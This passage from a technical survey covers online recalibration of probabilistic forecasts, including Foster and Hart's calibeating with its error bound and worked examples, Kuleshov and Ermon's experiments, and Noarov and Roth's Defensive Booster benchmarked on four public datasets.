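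Later work reduced the number of rounds needed to keep the average calibration error at most ε while raising the average squared error by at most ε². Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) report in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* that Kuleshov and Ermon's method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8$ rounds and a 2024 method needs $1/\varepsilon^4$. They reduce this to $1/\varepsilon^3$ and prove that no method can do better. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these are 100 million, 10,000 and 1,000 rounds. The $1/\varepsilon^3$ bound corresponds to a total calibration error of order $T^{2/3}$, so a forecaster who must also preserve accuracy this closely can't achieve the smaller exponents possible for ordinary calibration.

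### Calibeating

Foster and Hart aim to improve the original forecasts, not just preserve their accuracy. If it rained on 40 percent of the days with a forecast of 70 percent, changing all those forecasts to 40 percent would remove the calibration part of the Brier score for those days and leave the refinement part unchanged. The forecaster learns the 40 percent figure only at the end, but "calibeating" means achieving nearly the same improvement online, as the forecasts are made.

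Their method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same original forecast. The proof compares this running frequency with the final one. For n outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_n$ in a bin, let $\bar y_i$ be the mean of the first i. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-\bar y_n)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^n \Bigl(1-\frac1i\Bigr)(y_i-\bar y_{i-1})^2.$$

The left side is the squared error from using the final frequency throughout. Without the factor 1 − 1/i, the right side would be the squared error of the running frequencies. The difference is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is no more than ln n + 1. If the original forecaster uses k different values, the new Brier score is therefore at most

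$$\text{original refinement} + \frac{k(\ln T+1)}{T}.$$

For eleven values and 10,000 days, the extra term is about 0.011. The bound holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even if an adversary chooses both. Foster and Hart also show that no method can make the extra term smaller than order (log T)/T.

In the year with two halves, the method turns the forecasts of 75 and 25 percent into 100 and 0 percent after one day in each bin. It doesn't help the forecaster who always states 50 percent, whose new forecasts are 100 percent during the rainy half and then fall gradually back to 50, leaving the Brier score at about 0.25. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the same point about recalibration in general, which can correct the stated probabilities but can't recover information the original forecasts lack.

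The second case also shows that calibeating can damage calibration. During the dry half, the new forecasts are all above 50 percent and nearly all different, so their errors don't cancel. The average calibration error rises from zero to about 0.35. Foster and Hart give a second, randomized method whose forecasts are also calibrated.

Chen and colleagues show that any low-regret algorithm, run separately for each original forecast, can replace the running frequency. They also simultaneously achieve a total calibeating error of order $k \log T$ and a squared calibration error of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. When the original forecaster uses at most about $1/\varepsilon$ values, Hu, Tian and Yang achieve both an average calibration error of $\varepsilon$ and an excess Brier score of $\varepsilon^2$ in about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

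### Tests on data

Kuleshov and Ermon ran two tests on artificial data. In the first, the outcomes were fair coin tosses and the original forecaster stated 0.7 before every 1 and 0.3 before every 0. An ordinary calibration algorithm that didn't see these forecasts always stated 0.5. Their recalibration method learned to predict every toss correctly, and its calibration error was low after about 300 rounds.

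The second test used the threshold adversary, with random noise as the original forecasts. Kuleshov and Ermon report that their method ignored the noise and quickly became calibrated. No method can become calibrated if the adversary sees each announced forecast and the error is measured on those same forecasts. Either the adversary or the error measurement must have used the probabilities from which the forecaster drew her forecasts, rather than the forecasts she drew.

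Their other two tests used ordinary data:

- **Question answering.** They recalibrated a system's confidence in its answers on Free917, a dataset with 641 training and 276 test questions. The original probabilities were poorly calibrated below 0.9. The new ones were better, with about the same squared error.
- **Diabetes risk.** They predicted type 1 diabetes from 447,221 genetic markers in 3,443 people, of whom 1,963 had the disease. The original scores were poorly calibrated outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Recalibration made them almost perfectly calibrated, and the squared error came within 0.01 of the original.

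Foster and Hart's work on calibeating is theoretical. The more recent *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) solves a related problem and reports experiments. Its method builds more accurate forecasts from a weak learner, which is a learning algorithm for simple prediction rules, rather than correcting a finished forecaster.

In each round, the Defensive Booster uses the root-finding step of defensive forecasting to keep two kinds of sums small. One kind weights the residuals by the predictions of a simple rule, and the other weights them by the forecasts. Keeping the second sum small is a weaker condition than calibration, because errors at different forecasts can cancel. Noarov and Roth chose it because an adversary can keep calibration error from shrinking as fast as they wanted. Against an adaptive adversary, their method nearly matches the Brier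 score of the best weighted combination of simple rules, provided the weights aren't too large.

They tested it on four public datasets, keeping the data in each in its recorded order. The tasks were to predict whether a bank client would take out a term deposit, whether the electricity price in New South Wales would rise or fall, whether a flight would be late, and whether an office was occupied. The table gives the average Brier scores, with the number of weak learners in brackets.

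| Dataset | Defensive Booster (1) | Regression without boosting (1) | Online gradient boosting (100) | AdaBoost.OL (100) | Four boosting methods combined (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.0800 | 0.0845 | 0.0791 | 0.1046 | 0.0790 |
| Electricity | 0.0772 | 0.1957 | 0.1516 | 0.1007 | 0.1006 |
| Airlines | 0.2094 | 0.2190 | 0.2094 | 0.3417 | 0.2094 |
| Occupancy | 0.0071 | 0.0396 | 0.0159 | 0.0103 | 0.0101 |

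The Defensive Booster was clearly the best on electricity and occupancy, tied on airlines, and came close to the best score on the bank data. Methods with a hundred weak learners took 20 to 66 times as long per round.

None of these datasets is adversarial, since prices and flights didn't respond to the forecasts. Noarov and Roth also used sensor recordings of insects with deliberate changes in the data, some sudden and some gradual, but these changes were planned in advance and didn't react to the forecasts either. A version of the method designed to adapt to changes did better than the basic one on four of the five patterns and about equally well on the fifth. The comparisons use Brier score and classification error, so they show that the forecasts became more accurate but not how much of the gain came from better calibration.
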